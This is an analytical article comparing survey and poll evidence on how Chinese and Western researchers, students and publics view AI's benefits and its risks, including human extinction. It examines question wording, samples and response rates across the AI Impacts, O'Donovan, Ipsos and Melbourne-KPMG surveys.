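Opposition to a pause was strongest among people who worked on large models, at 45.71 percent. The centre's report describes this figure once as the share of these practitioners who opposed a pause and once as the share of opponents who were practitioners. Only the first description fits the numbers, because no whole number of people out of the 173 opponents gives 45.71 percent, while 32 out of 70 practitioners would. If the group did have 70 members, then 28 percent of everyone else opposed a pause, and a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance in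 a random sample.

Over 24 percent of these practitioners supported a halt to systems beyond GPT-4, even though a pause would have stopped their own work. The share was over 27 percent including those who wanted to pause all large models.

Concern about human extinction appears in this survey only in the written comments. People who supported a pause mentioned threats to human existence and the enslavement of humanity, as well as misuse, unemployment and the difficulty of explaining what large models do. The report has no usable counts of how many people gave each reason. Its one percentage, 0.15 percent for a view about competition between nations, would be less than one person out of 566.

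Most people who supported a pause were still optimistic about large models. Eighty-six percent of respondents expected continued research on these models to have a very or somewhat positive effect on society, and 84 percent expected the same for themselves. So at least 108 of the 187 people who supported a pause must have expected large models to be good for society. They may have wanted time to prepare. Several wrote that development was moving too fast for regulators and that ethical frameworks were incomplete.

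Respondents in psychology and cognitive science unanimously supported mandatory rules and were the most worried about society, with 24 percent expecting negative effects. The differences between fields need some caution because some groups may be small. The highest share who expected to suffer personally, 15.38 percent in health care, biology and neuroscience, could be just two people out of 13.

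By far the largest majority, almost 91 percent, supported making an "ethics, safety, and governance framework" mandatory for every large model used in social services. This requirement would cover only models in use, so it would not limit what a laboratory could train before release. Like the students' question on regulation, this one left the content of the rules open, so respondents could support them without accepting any particular drawback, which was not true of the pause.

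Combined, the totals again show that at least 77 percent of respondents both expected large models to benefit society and wanted mandatory frameworks. Corvino and Li later found the same mixture of optimism and support for regulation among students, and thought it distinctive of China. The 2023 survey offers a small test of this, because it reports support for frameworks separately for people who opposed a pause. Of those 173 people, 143 (82.66 percent) supported the frameworks, compared with, by subtraction, 371 of the other 393 respondents (94 percent).

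People who did not want to slow AI down were somewhat less supportive of rules, as one would expect in most countries, but even they supported rules by more than four to one. Opposing a pause isn't quite the same as being optimistic about AI, so this doesn't settle Corvino and Li's question. It does suggest that the usual pattern may exist in China, with much higher overall support for rules.

### How 68 percent and 17 percent can both be right

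Corvino and Li compare their 17 percent with American polls but don't mention the 68 percent from 2021, although they cite the same survey on their next question. The omission makes Chinese concern look more uniformly low than the evidence supports, but quoting only the 68 percent would be just as misleading.

The 2021 question was about what would happen if strong AI existed. The students' question didn't include that premise, so students who thought such machines would never exist had good reason to say they weren't worried. Similarly, very few people worry about asteroids, though most would agree that a large one heading for Earth would endanger humanity.

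The students' answers allow a rough test of how much this difference matters. Even if every worried student belonged to the half who expected AI to surpass humans, they would make up only about 35 percent of that half (17.32 divided by 50), about half of 68 percent.

The test leaves out the other half of the students, who didn't expect strong AI but might have seen a danger if asked to imagine it. Even if all of them had, which is very unlikely, adding their 50 percent to the 17.32 percent who were worried would give 67.32 percent, still slightly below the 2021 figure. So something besides taking strong AI for granted must have contributed to the gap.

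The most likely explanation is the difference between calling something a risk and worrying about it. Many of the 2021 respondents seem to have called extinction a risk without expecting it, since they still wanted strong AI or thought humans could live in harmony with it. If the centre had asked how worried they were, the result would surely have been lower than 68 percent.

American polls suggest that wording can affect the results a good deal. YouGov found that 44 percent of Americans considered extinction caused by AI very or somewhat likely. Corvino and Li report that Rethink Priorities got lower estimates when it asked about fixed periods instead.

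The answer options probably added to the gap. The 2021 survey seems to have offered only yes or no, while the students could choose a middle answer, as 19 percent did. Counting all of those as worried would raise the students' figure to 36 percent. To reach 68 percent, about half of the students who said they were not worried would also have had to agree that strong AI poses an existential risk. That is a lot of people, but it isn't implausible when the existence of strong AI is taken as given and respondents aren't asked how probable the disaster is.

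The other questions in each survey may also have affected the answers. The 2021 survey was entirely about strong AI. It included a question on whether humans and machines could coexist, which may have made respondents think about conflict between them. The student survey covered daily life, regulation and diplomacy. If the students answered in the published order, they had just compared AI with nuclear war and pandemics, which may have made AI seem a remote danger.

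The English text of the students' question did not specify a threat to humanity's existence. This should have narrowed the gap, since fewer than 17 percent might have been worried if the wording had been stricter.

The effect of the samples is harder to judge. The 2021 respondents had followed a link to a survey about strong AI, with no mention of payment, so they probably found the subject more important than did the students, who answered for a few yuan. Expertise in AI probably does not explain their higher figure, because the AI specialists among them were less convinced of the risk than the others. Fear of the authorities also seems unlikely to explain the difference. The students gave their WeChat IDs to get paid, but Corvino and Li considered only the questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States politically sensitive.

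The surveys were also taken three years apart. By 2024 the students had chatbots on their phones, and regularly using a helpful but error-prone assistant may have made the idea of AI ending humanity seem less real. But prominent scientists had spent the previous year warning about that risk. The surveys can't show which influence was stronger, and because they asked different questions, they can't show that concern in China fell at all.

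The 68 percent figure is good evidence that most of a large group of educated Chinese people, when they considered strong AI directly, did not dismiss the idea that it could endanger humanity's existence. It shouldn't count as evidence that existential risk ranks high in China, because nobody asked the 2021 respondents to weigh that risk against other dangers.

A new survey could show how much of the gap comes from wording by asking the same people both questions and having them give a probability and a date. No survey of AI researchers inside China from 2024 to 2026 appears to be public. The only figure for how many of them see an existential risk dates from the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

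## Chinese and Western respondents in international surveys of AI researchers

When AI researchers in China and the West answer the same survey questions, differences in wording can't explain differences in their answers. But the people who run these surveys rarely publish separate results for China. The most useful comparison is between researchers who studied in Asia and those who studied elsewhere, and it gives no evidence that the Asian group worries less. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who studied in Asia expected human-level AI sooner than those who studied in North America, and in 2023 their median estimate of the risk of human extinction was also higher.

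### The one greatest worry

The largest of these surveys, by O'Donovan and colleagues, includes no result for China or Asia. Its respondents were in 92 countries, with 25 percent in the United States and 11 percent in the United Kingdom. O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender, sector and three attitudes, such as whether people considered artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable. They report checking only one country separately, the UK, and researchers there did not differ substantially from the rest.

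The survey's best-known finding is that only 3.4 percent of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The team sorted written answers from 3,718 people into 51 categories by hand. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent).

The existential risk category was fairly narrow. Alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified safety fears (1.6 percent) and disempowerment (1.0 percent) were counted separately. One disempowerment answer was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which would count as existential if it were permanent. Together with existential risk, these categories add up to 12 percent, but the true share for this wider group of worries must be somewhat lower because one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

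Even if a Chinese figure existed, it would be imprecise. If the roughly 300 respondents in China answered the question at the same rate as everyone else, about 260 of them did, and 3.4 percent of 260 is nine people. A random sample of 260 would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points, so a Chinese share of 2 or 5 percent would be hard to distinguish from the overall 3.4 percent.

The questionnaire was in English, so the respondents in China have probably had more contact with the international debate about AI than many of their colleagues. That would make them more like Western researchers than the typical Chinese researcher is.

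### Forecasts by place of study

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences four times. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Each time, the team asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

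In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected AI to outperform humans at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this in 74 years. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

Grace and colleagues found that in 2022 and 2023, respondents with Asian degrees still expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with North American degrees. The forecast date for all respondents together moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

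This conflicts with the 2021 Chinese survey on strong AI, which concluded that Chinese respondents expected it somewhat later than experts elsewhere. The samples may explain the conflict, since most of the 2021 respondents did not work in AI. Given this conflict, one shouldn't assume that China's AI researchers are calm because they think powerful AI is a long way off.

A first degree from Asia is only a rough indicator of who works in China, because it also covers people from India, Japan and South Korea, as well as Chinese graduates who moved to California. The 2018 paper notes that many of its Asian respondents were by then studying or working outside Asia. A Beijing professor with an American bachelor's degree would count as North American. The results may therefore reflect where people grew up and trained more than the research community they belong to now.

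### Extinction estimates

In 2023, half of the respondents put the probability of AI causing human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5 percent or more. For the most general version of the question, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent from 1,321 answers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

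AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the survey, has the only published regional comparison of these estimates. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, and the medians for those who had studied in the United States, Europe and Asia were all at least 5 percent.

Grace does not say there how much higher the Asian median was, and a small shift in opinion could account for the difference. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers. If 49 percent of a group answer "10 percent" and the rest answer "5 percent", the median is 5 percent, but if 51 percent answer "10 percent", it is 10 percent.

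Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to take part, at 84 percent of the average rate. AI Impacts infers that without this bias, the results would have made AI appear closer and more dangerous. This inference is probably right, but the correction would be small. If 40 percent of the invited researchers had studied in Asia, for example, they would have made up about 34 percent of the respondents.

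The higher Asian estimates are consistent with the earlier Asian forecasts, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to think about what it might do. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 percent of those who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their top worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. But nobody seems to have tested whether the earlier forecasts explain the higher estimates.

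AI Impacts conducted its fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10 percent. They kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The forecast date for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved to 2042, and the median probability given to extinction or a similar outcome had risen from 5 to 10 percent.

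The underlying change is smaller than the doubling suggests. In 2024, 51 percent of respondents across the three versions of the extinction question gave a probability of at least 10 percent, compared with 38 to 51 percent in 2023, depending on the wording. Portfolio reports no regional results, so the latest comparison between Asia and the West is from October 2023.

Most respondents in these surveys support safety research. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues found that 68 percent of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 72 percent supported more safety research. Both figures combine researchers from many countries, so they can't show whether researchers in China agree.

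### Why one profession looks calm or alarmed

Portfolio sets the 3 percent from O'Donovan and colleagues beside the 10 percent from AI Impacts and argues that they do not contradict each other. The two surveys were only about five months apart, so a change of mood is an unlikely explanation. The range of results is wide:

| Question | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What one thing most worries you about AI? | O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 3.4 percent wrote about existential risk |
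| Do AI's risks outweigh its benefits? | O’Donovan and colleagues, mid-2024 | 9 percent said yes |
| How likely is it that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment? | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Median of 10 percent |
| How much concern does powerful AI with badly set goals deserve? | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 46 percent said substantial or extreme |
| How much concern does AI-assisted false information deserve? | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 83 percent said substantial or extreme |

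The last three rows come from the same sample. These respondents gave extinction a median probability of 10 percent, but far more of them thought false information warranted serious concern than thought AI with the wrong goals did. If AI Impacts had asked each of them to name one worry, probably only a small share would have named existential risk there too.

Suppose every researcher thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, but 97 out of 100 worry slightly more about something that is already happening, such as fraud or fake videos. If asked for their top worry, 3 percent would name existential risk, while if asked how likely it is, their median answer would be 5 percent. The first result looks reassuring and the second alarming, even though the researchers' views are the same in both cases.

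This can't fully explain the gap, because many researchers gave much higher probabilities. In December 2024, 26 percent of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or similar at 25 percent or more. If O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents held similar views, at most about one in eight of those who gave such high probabilities (3.4 percent divided by 26 percent) named existential risk as their top worry. One would expect someone who sincerely sees a one-in-four chance of human extinction to mention it.

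Some respondents may have thought the danger too distant to worry about now. The samples also differ, since O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who apply AI in other sciences or study its effects on society. Part of the explanation is probably that many respondents had no probability in mind until asked for one.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was also 5 percent. Grace rightly takes this to show that the result did not come from people already worried about AI. But because people who had hardly considered the subject gave the same answer as everyone else, the 5 percent is good evidence that most AI researchers won't rule out such a catastrophe, and much weaker evidence of how likely they think it is. Grace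 herself says the forecasts should be treated only as rough estimates.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. Chinese respondents seem less worried if one compares the 17 percent of students who were worried with the half of AI researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more. They seem far more worried if one compares the 68 percent from the 2021 Chinese survey with the 3 percent from O'Donovan and colleagues.

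### The dispute over AI Impacts' questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take part in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully before giving a number.

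Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it. He objected that the questions mentioned extinction without specifying how it would happen. Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to the effective altruism movement.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers see existential risk as a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. She also said she had written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity.

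Dietterich's point about assumptions is fair for some of the questions, but it doesn't explain the 5 percent median. The most general extinction question was about "future AI advances" and did not require respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything. In 2023, the median was 5 percent for three of the four related questions and 10 percent for the other.

Question order also explains less than one might expect. Grace says half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few people quit in protest.

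People like Dietterich, who looked at the questions and then left, are harder to account for. Grace estimates that they were about 15 percent of those who opened the survey, which would be roughly 490 people. If all of them would have answered "zero", the median would fall to the answer now at about the 41st percentile. Grace reports that the answer is still 5 percent at the 45th percentile but gives no figure for the 41st. The median could therefore be lower than 5 percent, but only if nearly all of these people thought the risk was negligible.

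A much larger group never opened the survey, and their views are unknown. Selection could push the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. At a public event at Harvard, which drew a very different crowd, the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent.

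O'Donovan and colleagues criticised AI Impacts' approach more broadly, arguing that treating researchers as experts who can predict the future, and asking them for probabilities, hides the diversity of their views. Grace criticised their survey in turn for its low response rate and for excluding about 20 percent of the completed questionnaires. She also called their choice of whom to survey unclear, which seems too harsh for the version published in 2026, where they explain that they invited a random sample from a list of 165,226 authors.

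This dispute matters more for the overall numbers than for the comparison between Asia and the West. If the wording raises everyone's estimate by about the same amount, people who studied in Asia will still give higher estimates than others. The comparison would be misleading only if the wording affected the groups differently, for instance because some respondents were less sure what an English phrase like "severe disempowerment" meant.

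### Second-hand reports of Chinese scepticism

The only recent evidence that Chinese AI researchers are more sceptical than those in the United States comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. The interviews were mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI builds a better one until progress no longer depends on people. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

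Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there about an intelligence explosion, though Field and colleagues do not say how many such participants there were. The one they quote, a professor at a Chinese university, had raised the idea on the Chinese social media platform Weibo and found that people there thought it impossible or years away. The professor added that Chinese AI companies concentrate on applications and want to use AI to make money.

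This is one person's account of what others think, and the people on Weibo may not have been researchers. The professor seems to take the idea seriously, predicting that companies will try to remove humans from AI research "by all means". The study counted only five American firms as frontier AI companies, so its interviews with frontier researchers included nobody from DeepSeek or any other Chinese laboratory. Field and colleagues call their international comparison speculative.

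The scepticism may not be specific to China. Participants described similar attitudes in Germany and the United Kingdom, and one contrasted them with Silicon Valley's "completely different mindset". The interviews also showed a divide between frontier companies, where people regularly discuss these scenarios, and universities, where doing so can harm a researcher's reputation. Comparing a professor in Beijing with an engineer at OpenAI would not separate the effect of country from that of employer.

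A researcher who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion may also still think AI is dangerous. They could expect steady progress over 20 years and fear that people will lose control at the end of it. They could also expect human-level AI early, because an intelligence explosion depends on how fast AI improves once it can do the research itself. In AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. Grace and colleagues don't break that answer down by region in their main text, so it isn't evidence for or against what the professor heard on Weibo.

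## Public polls in China and in Western countries

In public polls, Chinese respondents are about twice as likely as Americans to expect more benefit than harm from AI. The gap appears in surveys with different questions and samples, so it is probably real. Results on worry about AI are less consistent. Hardly any pollsters have asked the Chinese public about human extinction.

### The students and American adults

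The closest American match for the student survey is the April 2023 poll that Elsey and Moss ran for Rethink Priorities. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed answers from the 2,444 who passed attention checks. They weighted the answers to match American adults on characteristics such as age, sex, race, income, education and party. They also quote results from three other American pollsters.

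| Question (shortened) | Students, April 2024 (%) | US adults, Rethink Priorities, April 2023 (%) | US adults, other polls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in AI development | 35 for, 43 against | 51 for, 25 against | YouGov: 58 to 61 for, 19 to 23 against |
| Government regulation of AI | 85 for, 6 against | 70 for, 21 against | Monmouth: 55 for, 41 against; Harris-MITRE: 82 for |
| More good than harm | 80 agree, 7 disagree | 48 more good, 31 more harm, 19 balanced | Monmouth: 9 more good, 41 more harm, 46 equal |
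| Worry about AI in daily life | 31 worried, 49 not | 28 at least a fair amount, 72 little or not at all | |
| Worry about a threat to the human race | 17 worried | | YouGov: 46 very or somewhat concerned |
| Extinction caused by AI | | 9 at least moderately likely within 10 years, 22 within 50 | YouGov: 44 very or somewhat likely, no time limit |
| AI will be more intelligent than humans | 50 likely, 18 neutral or uncertain | 67 at least moderately likely, about 40 at least highly likely | |
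| AI's place among five causes of extinction | Last | Last, with 4 percent of choices | |

Among people who took a side, 67 percent of the Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll supported a pause, compared with 45 percent of the students. Timing may explain some of this gap, because the Americans answered within weeks of the open letter and the students answered a year later.

Wording probably matters less here. Elsey and Moss may have found less support for a pause than YouGov because they presented the case against it as well as the case for it. But one of YouGov's three versions also mentioned some opposition, and 60 percent still supported a pause.

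The largest relevant gap is in worry about the human race, reported by 17 percent of the students and 46 percent of the Americans in YouGov's poll. The students' question was worded more loosely, which may have made the gap smaller.

However, American answers about extinction depend on the time frame. When a poll set no time limit, 44 percent called extinction by AI likely, compared with 22 percent when the limit was 50 years. The two polls used slightly different answer scales, but the time limit is the most obvious reason for the difference. Many of the Americans who seemed alarmed may have been thinking more than 50 years ahead.

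American polls on whether AI will do more good than harm vary so much that the size of the gap with China is uncertain. Monmouth found that 9 percent of Americans expected more good than harm, and about three months later Elsey and Moss's poll for Rethink Priorities found 48 percent. That 39-point difference is larger than the 32-point gap between the Americans in the Rethink Priorities poll and the students. Elsey and Moss suspect that Monmouth's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" made people imagine hostile machines.

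The students were clearly more optimistic than the Americans, even using the higher American figure. The students had no "balanced" option, so comparing only people who took a side is fairer. Among those people, 91 percent of students and 61 percent of Americans expected more good than harm.

The students' support for regulation, by contrast, was not unusual. The 70 and 55 percent support in the American polls was for a specific proposal, a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Harris-MITRE, like Corvino and Li, asked about government regulation in general and found 82 percent support, close to the students' 85 percent.

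### Where the Americans look no more worried

In two respects, the Americans were no more worried than the students. First, they also put AI last among five causes of extinction. Four percent chose it as the most likely cause, while 8 percent chose a pandemic and 42 percent nuclear war. YouGov found widespread concern about extinction among Americans in the same month, so ranking AI last is compatible with such concern and isn't a sign that the Chinese students were unusually calm.

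Second, 72 percent of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, while 49 percent of the students were not worried. The scales differ, because a fifth of the students chose a middle answer that the Americans apparently did not have. The shares who were worried are similar, at 31 percent of students and 28 percent of Americans. So there is no evidence that the students worried less than Americans about AI in daily life, and they may have worried slightly more.

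Elsey and Moss also found that expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely associated with daily worry than believing it would cause extinction. They suggest that harms such as job losses are easier to picture, and that people may dwell on them more because they feel they can do something about them.

### Students are not adults in general

Comparing students at two elite universities with all American adults mixes the effect of country with the effects of age and education. This probably exaggerates the gap in views on the benefits of AI, because the students were young, highly educated and mostly men. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a survey of 20 countries by S. Wang, which found that men, younger people and the better educated had more positive attitudes to AI.

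In the Rethink Priorities poll, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to think there was some chance that AI would cause human extinction. If the same is true in China, the students' youth would have raised their concern about extinction, so it can't explain why they were less worried than Americans.

Age may explain part of the difference in support for a pause, since the oldest Americans favored one the most. But supporters outnumbered opponents in every group that Elsey and Moss examined, including the young. Elsey and Moss don't report the answers of young, highly educated American men separately, and nobody seems to have given the same questionnaire to students at comparable American universities.

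Elsey and Moss also asked respondents what percentage of other Americans they thought would call extinction by AI at least moderately likely within ten years. This technique would be useful in China, because people who hide an unpopular opinion may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13 percent, slightly above the 9 percent who gave that answer themselves. The gap could mean that a few people understated their fears, or that people are bad at guessing. Corvino and Li asked nothing similar in their nine questions.

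### The Ipsos polls since 2022

International polls avoid some of these problems by giving one questionnaire to adults in many countries. The best known is the AI Monitor from the polling company Ipsos. Corvino and Li report that in the 2022 survey, 78 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, the highest share of any country surveyed, compared with 35 percent in the United States.

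The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), tracks this question up to spring 2025. Agreement rose by 9 percentage points in China, which would bring it to about 87 percent. *China's Last Bus*, an article in Asterisk magazine that cites the AI Index, puts agreement at more than 85 percent in China and less than 45 percent in the United States.

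Optimism grew at a similar pace in parts of Europe, by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Europeans are still much less optimistic than the Chinese, but the gap with Germany and France has not widened. The AI Index notes that Ipsos supplied China's 2025 results and may not have included them in its own published reports, so they are harder to check than the rest.

Chinese respondents were also more excited about AI than Western respondents. In 2025, China and Indonesia had the highest shares of people who said AI products and services excited them. Fewer than half of respondents in either country said such products made them nervous, compared with an average of 52 percent across all 30 countries. In Ipsos's 2026 survey, according to CNN, 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 33 percent of Americans were excited.

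Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which summarizes the company's latest AI Monitor, reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common across 32 countries, often in the same people. Respondents in Europe and North America were more likely on average to feel nervous, while those in Asia and Latin America were more likely to feel excited and to see more benefits than drawbacks.

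Western countries also differ from one another in their attitudes to AI. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* groups the United States with Canada, Australia and Britain as countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI than others. Americans were also more likely than people in any other country surveyed to expect AI to make their economy worse. Using the United States to represent all Western countries therefore makes the contrast with China look sharper than using, say, Germany would.

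Ipsos recruits its Chinese respondents online, and such panels over-represent young, urban and educated people, who probably use AI more and have more to gain from it than other Chinese adults. The Chinese figures are therefore best read as the views of connected, mostly urban adults. The true national share that sees more benefits than drawbacks may be lower, but it would have to be much lower to match the American share.

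### The survey behind Xinhua's 69 percent

In September 2026, Xinhua, China's state news agency, published *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026). It reports that 69 percent of Chinese people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, citing only "a recent survey." Vivian Wang had reported the same figure six months earlier in a New York Times article, which the blog post *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes. Wang credited it to a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG.

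That survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), where the Chinese figure is indeed 69 percent. It is very probably Xinhua's source. Xinhua calls its source "recent", but a University of Melbourne announcement dates the fieldwork to between November 2024 and January 2025, at least 19 months before Xinhua's piece.

The survey's separate summaries for China and the United States give more detail:

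| Answer | China (%) | United States (%) | All 47 countries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 69 | 35 | 42 |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 10 | 45 | 32 |
| Benefits and risks balance | 21 | 20 | 26 |
| Expect a range of benefits | 89 | 70 | 83 |
| Have experienced or seen benefits | 82 | 61 | 73 |

The Chinese and American shares in the third row follow from the first two rows and are almost the same. The two countries therefore differ because far more Chinese respondents took the favourable side, not because more Americans were undecided. In Germany and the United Kingdom, 37 percent of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, as did 33 percent in France.

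The Chinese figure is well below Ipsos's figure of about 87 percent, although the two surveys were only a few months apart. The most likely reason is the difference in answer options. Ipsos asked whether people agreed with a favourable statement, while the University of Melbourne and KPMG asked them to compare benefits with risks and allowed them to answer that the two balanced. The results would match if nearly all of the 21 percent who chose balance would have agreed with Ipsos's statement. That is possible, but other differences probably contributed. The Melbourne question asked about "risks", which sounds more serious than Ipsos's "drawbacks", and about the effects of a specific application "for you personally".

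The two series also show different trends. In the 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 50 percent to 41 percent, with declines in 15 countries. Ipsos found rising optimism in many countries over roughly the same period. Whether attitudes toward AI appear to be improving therefore depends on the question asked, but both surveys found far more positive views in China than in the United States.

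### Hope differs more than fear

In the Melbourne survey, countries also differed much more in their hopes for AI than in their fears. Across the 47 countries, the share of respondents who thought benefits outweighed risks ranged from 30 percent in Australia to 74 percent in Nigeria. The share with moderate or high concern about negative outcomes ranged only from 67 percent in China to 87 percent in Greece.

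In most countries the top concern was cybersecurity or the loss of human contact, but in China job loss came first or tied for first. Unemployment would therefore probably have attracted many votes if it had been on the students' list of AI risks.

Chinese respondents were also less likely to want AI regulation than those in most other countries. The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that 63 percent of them thought it was required, compared with 70 percent across all countries, and that 69 percent considered current safeguards sufficient. (The 69 percent reported by Xinhua is a separate figure, about benefits.) This is some evidence against the idea that China is unusual in combining optimism with support for rules. Although a majority in China favours regulation, the optimistic Chinese public wants it somewhat less than others do, just as optimists in the Rethink Priorities poll were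 more likely than other Americans to reject it.

### A small comparison with Germany

Brauner and colleagues examined how people in Germany and China weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. Each participant rated 15 short descriptions, drawn at random from 71, of what AI might do or cause in the next decade. They rated how likely, risky and beneficial each one was, and how good or bad it was overall. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits for society, and the Germans were generally more cautious.

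The researchers then estimated how far the ratings of risk and benefit predicted the overall rating. In simplified form, with *R* for perceived risk and *B* for perceived benefit, the results were:

- China: overall rating = −0.463 × *R* + 0.484 × *B*
- Germany: overall rating = −0.337 × *R* + 0.715 × *B*

The Chinese participants gave risk almost as much weight as benefit, while the Germans gave benefit about twice as much weight as risk. The Chinese participants seem to have been more optimistic even though they fully considered the risks they saw.

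But the study used convenience samples of only 52 people in Germany and 60 in China, and the team chose the two countries because it had access to participants there. On average, about 11 German and 13 Chinese participants rated each description. The finding is suggestive, but applying it to either country would require a much larger sample.

An earlier comparison of the two countries by Sindermann and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found greater acceptance of AI in China but did not confirm a difference in fear of it. That fits the pattern in the Melbourne survey.

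### Explanations for the optimism

Xinhua offers three possible explanations: practical benefits in everyday life, stronger legal safeguards, and a society used to rapid change. As a state agency, it has an interest in promoting all three, but independent writers have suggested similar explanations.

Everyday use is the simplest explanation. In a Morgan Stanley survey that CNN reported, 80 percent of Chinese respondents used AI at least once a week, compared with 54 percent of Americans. People in the Melbourne survey who expected and experienced benefits were more likely to trust and accept AI. It is unclear which leads to which, since people who already like a technology are more willing to try it.

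Chatbots can't have started the optimism, because 78 percent of Chinese respondents already saw more benefits than drawbacks in the 2022 Ipsos survey, before ChatGPT. They may have been thinking of older uses of AI, such as face recognition and shopping app recommendations. More experience with AI can also bring bad results. In the Melbourne survey, 51 percent of Chinese respondents had experienced or seen negative outcomes from AI, compared with an average of 43 percent.

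Online samples may also exaggerate how widely people in China use AI. In the Melbourne survey, over 80 percent of Chinese employees regularly used it at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI contrasts this with population-wide data, which show more AI use in richer countries.

A second explanation is that people who have seen new technology arrive alongside rising incomes expect the next technology to help them too. Half of respondents in emerging economies thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 38 percent in advanced economies. But the figures for Brazil (44 percent), Mexico (42 percent) and Colombia (39 percent) were similar to those for Spain and Poland. This could still fit the explanation, because the three Latin American countries have grown far more slowly than China.

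Past economic growth may make people receptive to AI, but their optimism can still fade quickly. In India, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72 to 55 percent in two years, even though the economy was growing fast.

openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* gives a darker version of this explanation. It traces Chinese enthusiasm to memories of poverty and national humiliation, together with a conviction that nobody can resist technological progress. Asterisk's article adds that for people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s, optimism and fear can look the same from outside. A worker who rushes to learn AI tools because she is afraid of losing her job would look like an enthusiast in statistics on use. She might also tell a pollster that AI brings more benefits than drawbacks, since she plans to be among those who benefit.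 The high concern about job loss in China makes this reading plausible, but neither Ipsos nor the Melbourne team asked the questions that would test it.

The third explanation is trust in the government to keep AI under control. In an Edelman survey that CNN cited, 86 percent of Chinese respondents trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told CNN that people in China strongly believe the government will step in if something goes badly wrong. Ipsos links American pessimism about AI to general distrust and a belief that the economy favours the rich and powerful. Only 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country covered by the AI Index.

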